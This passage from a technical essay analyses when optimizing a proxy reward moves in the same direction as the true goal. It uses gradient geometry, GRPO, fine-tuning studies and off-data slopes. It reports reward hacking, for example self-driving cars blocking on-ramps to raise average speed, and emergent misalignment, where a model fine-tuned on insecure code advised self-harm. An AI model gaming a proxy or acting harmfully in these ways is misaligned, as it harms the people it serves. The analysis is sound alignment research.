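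To count dimensions by how much they matter, start with the spread of actions that the factory takes. Its covariance Σ is a table with a row and a column for each setting. The diagonal entries give the variance of each setting, and the others show which settings move together. The effective dimension is

d = (trace Σ)² / trace(Σ²).

*Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples* (Chun, Canatar and colleagues, 2025) applies the same formula, called the participation ratio, to brain recordings and to the internal activity of a language model. If the variation is spread equally over D independent directions and absent from the rest, d equals D. Adding another direction with a tiny variance barely changes d, whereas a strict count would go up by one.

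Suppose the factory's engineers routinely move 20 master controls by about 300 notches and the other 9,980 settings by about one notch, all independently. The variances are 90,000 and 1, so

d = (20 × 90,000 + 9,980)² / (20 × 90,000² + 9,980) ≈ 20.2.

Measuring each setting in units of its usual movement makes the slopes on the master controls 300 times larger. If the slopes per notch were random and unrelated for the two quantities, the new gradients would have an average squared dot product proportional to trace(Σ²) and average squared lengths proportional to trace Σ. Their typical cosine would then be about 1/√d, or 0.22, instead of 0.01. In 20 dimensions, two random directions have a cosine above 0.1 in size about two times out of three. In these units, the cosine is also the correlation between the changes in nail count and in usefulness that the engineers' actions produce, which matters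 for proxies that people choose because they correlate with the goal.

The effective dimension also depends on the units. If the engineers recalibrated every dial so that it usually moved by one new unit, Σ would be the identity and d would be 10,000. The typical cosine would still be 0.22, because a new unit on a master control would have 300 times the effect of a new unit elsewhere. The cosine depends on how far each dial usually moves multiplied by the effect of each unit of movement.

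Small samples make the effective dimension look too low. Under simplifying assumptions, Chun and colleagues find that the reciprocal of the usual estimate is about 1/(number of observations) + 1/(number of settings) + 1/(true dimension). If engineers recorded only 100 configurations of the 10,000 settings, a true dimension of 1,000 would be estimated at about 90.

### Marks's argument from limited actions

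The AI safety researcher Sam Marks has used a similar idea to argue that imperfect proxies may be safer than they look. Marks is responding to a theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell in which an optimizer can change each valued feature separately. Marks objects that agents choose actions rather than features, that the space of actions has far fewer dimensions, and that each action influences many features at once.

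People care about a content recommendation algorithm's advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but its proxy covers only the first two. By the theorem, the algorithm drives diversity and well-being to their minimum. Marks expects the four to be highly correlated over the states the algorithm can easily reach, which would make it hard to raise one without raising another. Raising two without raising a third would be harder still, and the difficulty would keep growing as the proxy covered more of what people value.

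In the factory example, let the proxy be the number of nails and the goal their straightness. These are separate features, so their gradients are perpendicular in feature space. Now suppose the manager can adjust only the hours of machine maintenance, and each hour adds 2 to both. The action space has one dimension, both gradients point along it, and the cosine is 1. If the manager can also adjust speed, and each unit of speed adds 1 to the number and subtracts 1 from straightness, the gradients become (2, 1) and (2, −1), and the cosine falls to 0.6. The manager can now make more nails by increasing speed and letting straightness fall, which was impossible when only maintenance could be adjusted.

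Marks cautions that which states are easy to reach depends on the optimizer's capability, and that a more capable optimizer finds ways to get one valued thing without another. For each level of capability, a proxy is good enough if its error stays within some margin, and that margin shrinks as capability grows. If systems learn their proxies from people, those proxies may also improve. Marks treats the outcome as depending on whether the proxies improve faster than the margin shrinks, and does not predict which will happen.

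However, having few actions makes cosines large in magnitude but not necessarily positive. If speed were the only thing the factory could adjust, the cosine between number and straightness would be −1. The argument also depends on the claim that the easily available actions mostly push valued things in the same direction. That is plausible for a neglected factory, where maintenance helps everything, but less so for Wentworth's well-run one, where only trade-offs are left.

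Whether the actions available to a factory or an algorithm tie features together depends on that factory or algorithm, since those actions are not a random sample. One could reply to Marks that few of the possible arrangements keep valued things tied together, so anyone who expects such an arrangement must explain why. But this reply treats all possible arrangements as equally likely, which is premise 2 again.

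### Two rewards on the same eight answers

When developers train a language model by reinforcement learning, two different rewards do not produce unrelated directions, because both rewards score the same answers. So although language models look like the best case for premise 2, the typical cosine of 0.00003 between two random directions among a billion weights does not apply to these rewards.

In GRPO, the model writes m answers to a prompt, and each answer i receives a reward rᵢ. The advantage of an answer is its reward relative to the others, in standard deviations:

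Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the rewards) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

Each answer also has a score vector sᵢ, the direction in the model's weights that makes that answer more likely fastest. The policy gradient for the prompt is the weighted sum

(A₁s₁ + A₂s₂ + … + Aₘsₘ) / m.

The update moves the weights to make good answers more likely and bad ones less likely. If a proxy replaces the goal as the reward, the advantages change to B₁, …, Bₘ, but the score vectors stay the same.

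Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, turn this into a lemma about angles. The dot product of the two gradients is the sum of AᵢBⱼ(sᵢ · sⱼ) over all pairs of answers, divided by m². Collect the dot products sᵢ · sⱼ in a table K with m rows and m columns. Then

cos θ = AᵀKB / √(AᵀKA · BᵀKB).

This is the formula for a change of units, with K in place of M. Equivalently, it is the ordinary cosine between the advantage vectors A and B after each is multiplied by K^(1/2), the matrix whose square is K. The model's billions of weights enter the formula only through K, which has 64 entries if there are eight answers.

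In the simplest case, the score vectors are equally long and perpendicular to one another, so the cross terms vanish and the cosine between the two gradients equals the correlation between the two rewards over the sampled answers. Suppose that, of eight sampled answers, the goal marks 1, 2, 3 and 4 as correct and the proxy marks 1, 2, 3 and 5. Every advantage is +1 or −1. The two rewards agree on six answers and disagree on two, so the cosine is (6 − 2)/8 = 0.5, however many weights the model has. High dimension even helps the proxy here if it makes the score vectors of different answers nearly perpendicular, because the cosine then matches the correlation between the rewards almost exactly.

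Real answers often share phrases and steps, so their score vectors overlap. Wang and colleagues describe this with a number κ, the ratio of the most to the least that K stretches any advantage vector, in squared length. In the simplest case κ is 1. For rewards with correlation γ, they prove that the cosine is at most

(κ(1 + γ) − (1 − γ)) / (κ(1 + γ) + (1 − γ)).

Applying the same theorem to the proxy with its sign reversed gives a lower bound. For a correlation of 0.5, the cosine must lie between 0.2 and 0.71 if κ is 2, and between −0.54 and 0.94 if κ is 10. The cosine is guaranteed to be positive only if κ is below (1 + γ)/(1 − γ), which is 3 here. So correlated rewards can have perpendicular or even opposed gradients, but only when the answers overlap unfavourably, and the number of weights does not affect this.

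Unrelated rewards also typically give a cosine much larger than 0.00003. The eight advantages sum to zero, so they vary in only seven dimensions, and the typical cosine between two unrelated rewards is 1/√7, or 0.38, in the simplest case. Over a batch of 64 prompts, the dimension is 448 and the typical cosine is 0.047. As the batch grows, the cosine shrinks towards zero if the rewards are unrelated and settles at their average correlation if they are correlated.

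The lemma is exact for plain gradient steps on answers that the current model has just written. It does not cover optimizers that rescale each weight or answers that the model will write later. Wang and colleagues tested whether the gap between the advantage vectors matters in practice. They used agreement with the majority of the model's own answers as a proxy for correctness, and obtained true labels for 20% of the maths problems. Labelling the problems with the largest gap raised the average score on six benchmarks from 32.0 to 35.0 for a model with four billion weights and from 36.5 to 39.5 for one with eight billion, compared with using no true labels. Labelling randomly chosen problems hardly helped the smaller of these models and slightly hurt the larger. Neither method helped a model with 1.7 billion weights, so the gap is useful for choosing problems to label but does not guarantee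 an improvement.

### How few directions fine-tuning uses

Several recent measurements suggest that fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a finished model to some purpose, needs very few directions. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) froze a model's 7.6 billion weights and used reinforcement learning to adjust 13 numbers. Each number controls a fixed random mixture of the strongest directions in the model's weight matrices. Accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, rose from 76% to 91%, and with 120 numbers it reached 95%. If no direction in the weights were favoured, the best step within 13 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.00004 with the reward's gradient. The result therefore suggests that some directions matter far more than most.

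The kind of training makes a difference. When the model instead learned by imitating worked solutions, 13 numbers gave 83% and 120 gave 84%. Morris and colleagues suggest that imitation makes a model absorb every detail of the examples, relevant or not, while a reward identifies what matters. They also note that the original training of models in this family may have included similar problems.

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *You Only Need Minimal RLVR Training*, trained three models on mathematics in the ordinary way and then examined the path the weights took. Keeping a single direction of change for each block of weights preserved nearly all of the gain in accuracy. Movement along that direction was so steady that they could often predict the finished model from the first 15% to 20% of training. For the smallest model, the predicted model scored 71.6% on a standard test, compared with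 71.5% after full training and 48.2% before training. Any straight path is one-dimensional, even one in a random direction, so this result shows that a training run follows a simple path but not that runs with different rewards move in the same direction.

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (2025) bears more directly on that question. It examined about 500 adapters, which are small sets of extra weights, trained for different tasks on top of one language model, Mistral-7B. The adapters shared a low-dimensional space. If training for a proxy and training for a goal both move a model within such a space, the size of the cosine expected by chance between the two changes depends on the dimension of that space, not on the model's seven billion weights.

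The number of directions in a fine-tuning update depends heavily on how they are counted. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) found that reinforcement learning changed only 5% to 30% of the weights, yet the changes to almost every weight matrix used nearly all of the directions available in it. This seems to contradict the findings above, but *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline* (Altaf, 2026) reports very different results from two measures of the same fine-tuned model, which had half a billion weights. A count of every direction at least 1% as strong as the strongest came to 97% of the maximum, against 99.6% for pure noise. The participation ratio, the measure of effective dimension above, came to 38%, against 75% for noise. The update has a few strong directions and many weak ones, and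 the simple count mostly reflects the weak ones. Rounding can also mislead, since low-precision storage erased so many small changes in Altaf's first runs that 77% to 98% of the weights never moved.

By these measures the weights move in far more than twenty directions. But the experiments with 13 numbers and with single directions suggest that most of this movement does not affect the reward. For premise 2, only the directions that affect the proxy and the goal count. There seem to be far fewer of these than there are weights, and there may be fewer than the directions in which the weights move.

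Directions that do little for the reward can still be harmful. Altaf also replaced the change that post-training had made to a model's weights with a random change of the same size, and in one case accuracy on GSM8K fell from 60% to 5%. This is the second-order damage one would expect from a long random step away from well-tuned weights.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Changes that developers make for one purpose can also systematically shift unrelated behaviour. The best-known example is emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow set of bad examples makes it behave badly in general. Betley and colleagues discovered it when they fine-tuned the language model GPT-4o only on insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as advising users to electrocute themselves.

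Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, repeated the experiment with eight models and 13 narrow datasets, such as wrong legal advice and insecure code. They measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, from deception to abusive language, and left out test questions on the subject of the training data. The average shift was 0.233, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible behaviour. Models trained on good examples, in nearly all cases answers to the same prompts, shifted by −0.023. The shift therefore depended on the content of the narrow training, not just on further training.

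The eight behaviours also moved together. The effective dimension of their shifts was 1.63, compared with 7.38 after the labels were randomly shuffled. Domingues and colleagues subtracted each dataset's average before calculating this, so the figure mainly shows that a model that shifts a lot in one behaviour shifts a lot in the others. It does not establish that the weights moved along one shared direction. The effect is also not universal, since one recent model shifted by only 0.001, perhaps because the adapters could change only part of its unusual architecture.

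Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, measured the angle in a model with 14 billion weights. The proxy direction was the first training step on insecure code. The other direction was the gradient of the model's preference for misaligned over aligned answers to unrelated questions. Their cosine was about 0.02, an angle of 88.9 degrees, so the two directions were nearly perpendicular. But the cosine for a random direction was 0.0000029, several thousand times smaller, so they were far from random relative to each other.

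However, the overlap also appeared with harmless data. A first step on harmless conversations had a cosine of 0.023, slightly higher than for insecure code, and a step on insecure code had a cosine of 0.032 after Nadaf destroyed the link between the code and its prompts. Presenting the same insecure code as teaching material lowered the effect by only about 7%. Most of the overlap seems to come from something common to all training on real text, but Nadaf does not establish what that is. The source hardly matters for premise 2, since any common component keeps gradients from being independent.

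Before any training on bad examples, Nadaf also identified a handful of directions in the model's internal activity that distinguish a reckless speaker from a careful one. Blocking these directions during fine-tuning on bad examples cut the rate of broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while blocking the same number of random directions had no effect. Blocking the identified directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour, which suggests that in this model the narrow behaviour and the broad misalignment depend on the same few directions.

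## Does a proxy that correlates with the goal share its gradient?

People usually choose a proxy because it has risen and fallen with the goal in the cases they have seen. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines a proxy reward as one that correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions produced by a base policy, which is some ordinary way of behaving. This correlation does not guarantee that the gradients align, because it compares values across many examples, while an optimizer follows the slope at one point. So the fact that the proxy was not chosen at random does not by itself refute premise 2. A proxy can match the goal's values almost perfectly and still have a nearly perpendicular gradient. This happens if the examples never vary in most of the directions in which the optimizer can move, or if the proxy has ripples too small to affect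 its values much but steep enough to dominate its slope.

### Correlation is a cosine weighted by the data

Suppose that the nail count and usefulness are both linear in the factory's settings, so that P = p·a and G = g·a, where a is the list of settings. The gradients are then p and g everywhere. Head office has records of many past configurations, and their covariance is Σ. The covariance of P and G over these records is the sum of pᵢgⱼ times the covariance of settings i and j, over all pairs of settings, which is pᵀΣg. Putting p in place of g gives the variance of P, and likewise for G, so

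correlation = pᵀΣg / √(pᵀΣp · gᵀΣg).

This is the formula for a cosine after a change of units, with Σ in place of M. If the records vary equally in all directions, Σ is a multiple of the identity and the multiple cancels, so the correlation equals the ordinary cosine. For any other Σ, the correlation differs from the cosine for some pairs of gradients.

In the factory with two settings, the gradients of nail count and usefulness are perpendicular when the settings are measured in notches, but the two quantities can still be strongly correlated in the records. If past managers varied the wire speed by about ten notches and the mould size by about one, independently, the correlation is 0.98. If they instead varied the mould size by about ten notches and the wire speed by about one, it is −0.98.

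Wang and colleagues' bound for rewards on sampled answers also applies here, with κ as the ratio of the records' largest variance in any direction to their smallest. A correlation of 0.9 guarantees a positive cosine only if κ is below 19, and a correlation of 0.99 only if κ is below 199. If the records don't vary in some direction, κ is infinite, and even a perfect correlation guarantees nothing about the cosine.

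### A perfect correlation with nearly perpendicular gradients

Now suppose a factory has a million settings, but its records vary in only 100 directions, by the same amount in each. We call these the data directions and the other 999,900 the off-data directions. Within the data directions, the gradients of P and G are identical and have length 1. Each gradient also has an off-data component of length 10, which points in a random direction drawn independently for P and G.

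The off-data parts add the same constant to every record, so they have no effect on the correlation, which is exactly 1. The cosine is another matter. The data directions contribute 1 to the dot product, and the off-data parts contribute 10 × 10 × c, where c is the cosine between two random directions in 999,900 dimensions and has a typical size of 0.001. Each gradient has length √(1 + 100), or about 10.05. Therefore

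cos θ = (1 + 100c) / 101,

which is about 0.01, with a random spread of about 0.001. The angle is 89.4 degrees.

This cosine is ten standard deviations above the average of zero for random directions, so we can be confident that it is positive. For each unit a manager moves along the proxy's gradient, the proxy rises by about 10 and the goal by about 0.1. If the manager moves only in directions in which the records vary, the goal rises by 1 per unit, but the proxy rises by only about 1, so a manager who watches the proxy would think this step was worse.

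The example still holds if the settings in the records also vary slightly in every off-data direction. If they varied a hundredth as much in those directions as in the data directions, the correlation would be 0.99 and the cosine would still be 0.01. If they varied a tenth as much, the correlation would fall to 0.5, so broader records would reveal the problem.

The result in this example depends on how steep the two off-data parts are. If they have lengths a and b, and the cosine between them is c, then the cosine between the full gradients is (1 + abc)/√((1 + a²)(1 + b²)).

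| Off-data slope of the proxy | Off-data slope of the goal | Cosine | Random spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | none |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | none |
| 0 | 10 | 0.10 | none |
| 10 | 10 | 0.01 | 0.001 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.0001 | 0.001 |

The correlation on the data is 1 in every row. Premise 2 is true for practical purposes in the last row, where the cosine is positive only about 54% of the time, but it is badly wrong in the second row. So we can't tell from the correlation whether premise 2 holds. That depends on how steep the proxy and the goal are in directions that nobody has tried.

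Anders, Pasliev and colleagues (2020), in *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent*, proved that the data do not limit those slopes. They were studying a different problem, how banks and other institutions may use a model's gradient to explain its decisions. In their simplest example, a bank scores loan applicants on gender and income with weights of 0.9 and 0.1, so the gradient shows the discrimination. The bank then adds a third feature, taxes paid, which is always 0.4 times income. Since 0.4 × income − taxes is zero for every applicant, the bank can add a thousand times that quantity to the score without changing any decision. The gradient changes from (0.9, 0.1, 0) to (0.9, 400.1, −1000), which makes gender look irrelevant.

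The cosine between those two gradients is 0.04, an angle of about 88 degrees, even though the two models agree on every possible applicant. This example has only three dimensions and no randomness. The third applicant feature repeats the second, which creates one off-data direction, and that is enough to make the gradients nearly orthogonal.

The general theorem also covers curved data. If the data lie on a smooth d-dimensional surface in a D-dimensional space, then for any smooth function on the surface and any smooth choice of slopes at right angles to it, some function on the whole space has those values and slopes. A function can therefore be perfectly accurate on the data and still have steep slopes in directions that lead away from the data. Anders and colleagues also trained image classifiers to keep their outputs while their gradients formed a picture chosen in advance, and the result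 held on test images. The theorem does not show whether ordinary training produces steep off-data slopes, but *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* (Bordt, Upadhyay and colleagues, 2022) found that accuracy on new data does not by itself make a network's gradient lie along the data directions.

### What a correlation does guarantee

For an optimizer that changes only how often it does familiar things, a correlation is worth a good deal. Laidlaw and colleagues proved a lower bound on the gain in true reward in this case, and Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derived a tighter one. Measure both rewards in standard deviations over the base policy's behaviour. Let Δ be the rise in the proxy, and let D be the size of the change in behaviour, which is the root mean square of the relative change in how often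 each action occurs in each situation. If the correlation is r, the true reward rises by at least

rΔ − √(1 − r²) √(D² − Δ²).

Geometrically, the change in behaviour is an arrow of length D at an angle α to the direction that raises the proxy fastest. If β is the angle whose cosine is r, then Δ is D cos α and the bound is D cos(α + β), because the two angles add in the worst case. A correlation of 0.9 gives a β of about 26 degrees, so the true reward must rise as long as the change in behaviour is within about 64 degrees of the direction that raises the proxy fastest.

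| Size of the change, D | Rise in the proxy | Guaranteed change in the true reward, r = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | +0.90 |
| 2 | 1 | +0.15 |
| 3 | 1 | −0.33 |

In this space of behaviours, a proxy that correlates with the goal does share its gradient, and the cosine between the two gradients equals the correlation. The earlier result about two rewards on the same eight answers is an example. However, the theorem assumes that the new policy never does anything that the base policy never does. Liu and colleagues note that the correlation constraint is "vacuous" for behaviour outside the base policy's range, and the true reward there could be arbitrarily bad.

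A proxy that correlates with the goal under the base policy can fail outside that policy's usual behaviour, as happened in a traffic simulation that Laidlaw and colleagues used. A few self-driving cars share a motorway with human drivers, the goal is a short total commute, and the proxy is average speed. When the base policy is ordinary driving, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. But when the cars learned to maximize average speed, they blocked the on-ramps, which kept the motorway clear and left the cars on the ramps at a standstill. The true reward fell from −2,280 to −57,380. Human drivers almost never stop indefinitely on a ramp, so the correlation in their driving data contained practically no information about doing so. When the training also penalized departures from the base policy's behaviour, the true reward rose to −1,150 instead.

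### Close values with different slopes

Off-data directions are not needed for slopes to go wrong. Let the inputs be independent standard normal numbers, so that the data vary equally in all directions, and take

G = x₁ and P = x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₂).

Suppose the goal is G = x₁, with variance 1, and the proxy is P = x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₂), where x₂ is independent of x₁. The added ripple has a variance of 0.005, so the correlation between P and G is 1/√1.005, or 0.9975, which few real proxies match. But ∇G is (1, 0) and ∇P is (1, 10 cos(100x₂)). At a typical point, where cos²(100x₂) is about a half, the angle between the gradients has a cosine of 1/√51, or 0.14. The angle is about 82 degrees, so the gradients are nearly orthogonal even in two dimensions.

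If the ripple runs along x₁ instead, so that P = x₁ + 0.1 sin(100x₁), the correlation is the same but the optimizer does worse. The slope of P is now 1 + 10 cos(100x₁), which is negative at 47% of points. An optimizer that takes small steps climbs to the nearest crest, at most 0.06 away, and stays there. *Jacobian-Enhanced Neural Networks* (2024) reports this kind of failure with a neural network fitted to the Rosenbrock function, a standard test problem with a long, nearly flat valley. The optimizer followed the network's slopes and got stuck in one of the false low points created by ripples smaller than the network's prediction error.

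The formula for linear functions covered only one way that agreement in values can differ from agreement in slopes. For curved functions, we can use the Hermite expansion, which splits a function of standard normal inputs into a constant, a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. In one variable, these parts are multiples of 1, x, x² − 1, x³ − 3x and further polynomials of increasing degree. The lower-order terms in these polynomials make the parts uncorrelated, so the function's variance is the sum of the variances of its parts.

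A slope counts each part according to its degree. The block of degree k has a mean square of k! (k factorial), and its derivative is k times the block of degree k − 1. The derivative's mean square is therefore k² × (k − 1)!, which is k times k!. *Central limit theorems for conic intrinsic volumes and Wiener chaos analysis* (2026) proves the same for any number of variables: the mean squared length of the gradient is the sum of the variances of the parts, each multiplied by its degree. Applying this to P + G and to P − G and subtracting gives the version for two functions. If cₖ is the average product of their degree-k parts, then

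covariance of P and G = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ + …

average of ∇P · ∇G = c₁ + 2c₂ + 3c₃ + …

Correlation and slope agreement thus average over the same parts, but slope agreement gives far more weight to fine detail. In the ripple example, 0.1 sin(100x₂) has a mean squared slope of 50 and a variance of 0.005. The ratio is 10,000, so the ripple behaves like a part of degree 10,000. It makes up 0.5% of the proxy's variance but 98% of its mean squared slope.

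Suppose a proxy equals a linear goal plus an unrelated error with 1% of the goal's variance. The proxy's correlation with the goal is 0.995 whatever the error's degree. The cosine between their gradients, computed from average squared lengths, is 0.95 if the error has degree 10, 0.71 for degree 100 and 0.10 for degree 10,000. So how closely the gradients align at a given correlation depends on how fine-grained the error is.

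The dependence runs in one direction only. Every part other than the constant has degree at least 1, so multiplying by the degree can never make a part count for less. It follows that

variance of f ≤ mean squared length of ∇f,

which is the Gaussian Poincaré inequality. Let f be the error P − G. If the proxy's slopes are close to the goal's on average, then its values must be close too, apart from a constant, which makes no difference to an optimizer. The number of dimensions does not appear in the inequality. There is no converse, as the ripple shows, with a value error of 0.005 and a slope error of 50. This is the theoretical case for gradient matching, in which engineers fit a proxy to slopes as well as values.

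A limit on curvature supplies the missing converse. Ibata, Tenachi and colleagues (2026), in *NestyNet. I. Physics Functions Are Hard to Fit with Neural Networks*, use a classical inequality for errors that die away at large distances:

(slope error)² ≤ (value error) × (curvature error),

with each error a root mean square. For a pure ripple the two sides are equal. The ripple above has a value error of 0.071, a slope error of 7.1 and a curvature error of 707, and 7.1² is about 0.071 × 707.

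Ibata and colleagues then found that real fitting errors behave almost like pure ripples. They fitted 120 equations from physics with three kinds of neural-network model. In 356 of the 360 fits, the actual slope error was within a factor of two of the largest value the inequality allows. They suggest that training captures the function down to some level of detail and leaves an error concentrated in slightly finer detail. A better fit to the values therefore improves the slopes little if the curvature error grows at the same time. Some ordinary networks had this problem, with curvature more than 10% above the true function's on 25 of the equations.

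These results are also mildly encouraging for proxies. With 5,000 points for a smooth function of three variables, the model Ibata and colleagues designed was off by 0.04% in its values and 0.31% in its gradient. If the error in a proxy's gradient is a fraction δ of the size of the goal's gradient, with δ below 1, the cosine between the two gradients is at least √(1 − δ²), which is about 0.87 even for an error of 50%. But these equations have few inputs, and the tests used points from the same region as the training data, which varied in every direction. Neither condition holds for the factory with a million settings.

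Averaging also helps with ripples. The coefficients of a function's linear part equal its average gradient over the data. In the example with the ripple along x₂, the average of ∇P is (1, 0) to any practical precision, which is the gradient of the goal. A manager doesn't need to average over all the data, because averaging over configurations scattered around the current one with a standard deviation of 0.03 reduces the ripple's slope from 10 to 0.11 and raises the cosine with the goal's gradient above 0.99. Averaging cannot correct a slope that is wrong in the same way everywhere, such as the off-data slopes of a linear proxy.

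### Is unrelated error harmless?

John Maxwell replied to such worries that a proxy equal to the goal plus unrelated error still points towards the goal, with a cosine of about 1/√(1 + r²) if the error is r times as steep as the goal. For the ripple along x₂, r is typically 7.1, which gives the 0.14 found above. This low cosine does little lasting harm. The ripple is only 0.1 high, so an optimizer that takes small steps soon reaches a crest in x₂. From then on the ripple has no slope, so the cosine is 1 and the optimizer raises x₁ unhindered.

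The reply is right about the case it describes, in which the proxy's error is unrelated to the goal, but the factory with a million settings is not such a case. There, the goal has off-data slopes that the proxy lacks. The error is the proxy minus the goal, so it contains those slopes with the sign reversed and is strongly related to the goal. Maxwell's formula would give a cosine of 0.58, but the true figure is 0.01. The formula applies to a proxy that adds something to the goal, and a proxy fitted to limited data also leaves something out. In the table for that factory, Maxwell's case is the row in which the goal is flat off the data. The ripple along x₁ shows a different problem. The slopes of error and goal are uncorrelated on average, but at nearly half of all points the error's slope is opposed to the goal's and steeper.

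Maxwell went further and argued that it is still best to maximize such a proxy as hard as possible, because its highest values tend to occur where both the error and the goal are high. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows when this is true. Suppose one picks at random among outcomes whose proxy score exceeds some threshold. If error and goal are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, each accounts for half of a high score on average, so the average goal value rises without limit as the threshold rises. The same holds for any independent error whose extreme values are rare enough, provided the goal has no upper limit.

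The conclusion reverses if the error is heavy-tailed, meaning that huge values are uncommon but not negligible, and the goal's extremes are sufficiently rarer. A very high score then almost always comes from one enormous error, and the expected goal falls back to what it was without selection. Kwa and colleagues examined two reward models for language models and found scores that looked mostly light-tailed, which favors Maxwell's argument. But their positive results require errors to be independent of the goal, and they add that real errors probably are not.

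Maxwell's caveat is that a machine-learning model's error probably grows away from its training data. This is serious because an error that grows in some direction has a slope in that direction, and an optimizer that follows ∇P will move that way wherever the error is positive. The traffic simulation fits this pattern, since the cars scored highly in conditions where average speed was no longer a useful guide.

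### An experiment with small networks

Scott Garrabrant asked whether following a gradient is a more dangerous way to optimize a proxy than random sampling. He suspected that human approval is a good guide to value among randomly sampled plans but a bad one among plans refined by local search. Evan Hubinger and Peter Schmidt-Nielsen tested the general idea with artificial goals and proxies.

Each goal was a small neural network with ten inputs between 0 and 1, first trained on 1,023 random points because untrained networks were so smooth that a proxy could copy them easily. Each proxy was a network of the same design, fitted to the goal's values at only 50 points. The experiment drew a million random points and made a second set by moving each point 50 steps up the proxy's gradient. It then sorted both sets into narrow bands of proxy score and compared the goal's value within each band, averaging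 over ten repetitions.

At equal proxy scores, the points that had followed the gradient were fairly consistently worse on the goal than the random points. When Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen instead fitted the proxy to the goal's slopes at the 50 points, the gradient-following points were better.

The difference between value error and slope error is a plausible explanation. Among random points with a high proxy score, the share of the score that comes from error depends on the error's share of the variance. When a point climbs the gradient, the share of its gain that comes from error depends on the error's share of the squared slope. The ripple along x₂ accounts for 0.5% of the variance but 98% of the squared slope at the start of the climb. Two points can therefore have the same proxy score even though one gained it mostly from error.

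A point that followed the gradient was worse than a random point with the same score, but it usually had a higher score than it began with, so the climb may still have improved the goal. Hubinger and Schmidt-Nielsen did not measure any angles. With ten inputs, even random directions have a typical cosine of 0.32, so the experiment cannot test what happens in thousands of dimensions. The proxy fitted to slopes was also fitted to more data, ten slopes per point instead of one value, which may explain some of its advantage.

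Other participants doubted that random functions were a useful model. Wentworth thought they were the wrong setting for realistic cases of Goodhart's law and offered the nail factory as a better one. David Manheim, who had tried similar simulations with random polynomials, agreed. He argued that people choose measures by reasoning about causes, some of which they get wrong, rather than by picking at random among measures that correlate highly with the goal.

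## Where does a learned proxy's gradient point when the training data give no guidance?

In the example of the factory with a million settings, we assumed that the proxy's off-data slopes were random. Ordinary training can produce such slopes in a neural network, and in one simple case premise 2 is exactly true of the off-data part of the network's gradient.

### Weights that training never changes

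Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, studied a small network that sorts inputs into two classes. An input x is a list of d numbers. Each of the network's m neurons has a weight vector wᵢ, also of d numbers, and outputs wᵢ · x if that is positive and zero otherwise. The network's score is the sum of these outputs, each multiplied by either 1/√m or −1/√m. Every entry of every wᵢ starts as an independent random number with mean zero and variance 1/d. Gradient descent then adjusts only the wᵢ.

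Suppose all the training inputs lie in a flat subspace of d − ℓ dimensions, which leaves ℓ off-data directions. The score depends on wᵢ only through wᵢ · x, so training on an example x changes wᵢ by a multiple of x. These changes all lie in the data subspace, so the part of wᵢ perpendicular to that subspace keeps its random starting value however long training lasts.

At a data point x₀, the network's gradient is a sum of the weight vectors of the active neurons, meaning those with positive output, with their multipliers. If k of the m neurons are active, the off-data part of the gradient has a length of at least

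√(kℓ / 2md)

with probability at least 1 − e^(−ℓ/16). The bound depends on just two fractions, the share of neurons that are active (k/m) and the share of directions that are off-data (ℓ/d). The typical length is √2 times the bound. The k random vectors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so their squared lengths simply add up.

For premise 2, the direction of this off-data part matters more than its length. Which neurons are active depends only on the parts of the weights that lie along the data. The off-data parts of the weights are independent of these and equally likely to point in any direction. The off-data part of the gradient therefore points in a random direction in ℓ dimensions, independent of the goal, and its cosine with the off-data part of the goal's gradient is typically 1/√ℓ in magnitude.

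Melamed and colleagues measured how the images in two standard collections vary. In CIFAR10, a set of small colour photographs each described by 3,072 numbers, 98 directions account for 90% of the variance. In MNIST, a set of handwritten digits with 784 pixels each, 86 directions account for the same share. If the CIFAR10 images did not vary in the other 2,974 directions and half the neurons were active, the bound would be √(0.5 × 0.968 / 2), or 0.49, with a chance of failure below 10⁻⁸⁰. The typical cosine with the goal's off-data slope would be 0.018.

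A slope of 0.49 is steep for such a network. Two images with pixel values of ordinary size are roughly √d ≈ 55 apart, so a score that changes by one unit between them has an average slope of only about 0.018. Melamed and Caruana (2023) use this comparison in *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* to argue that steep slopes are a sign of off-data directions.

Steep off-data slopes are one explanation for adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, often invisibly, so that a classifier gets them wrong. Melamed and colleagues prove that if the off-data directions far outnumber the neurons, a short step off the data flips the network's answer, and the same direction works for every data point.

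### Two ways to flatten the random part

The simplest remedy is to start with smaller weights. If the starting weights have standard deviation β, the off-data slope is at most β√(2kℓ/m), with the same high probability. The usual β is 1/√d, or 0.018 for CIFAR10. Lowering it to 1/(d√2), or 0.00023, caps the off-data slope at 0.018, the same size as the ordinary slope between two images.

The other remedy is L2 regularization, a penalty on the squared size of the weights. It multiplies every weight by 1 − ηλ at each training step, where η is the step size and λ the strength of the penalty. The examples counteract this shrinkage only in directions the data span, so after T steps the random part, which lies outside those directions, has been multiplied by (1 − ηλ)ᵀ. With η = 0.1 and λ = 0.001, it takes about 44,000 steps to reach the same cap.

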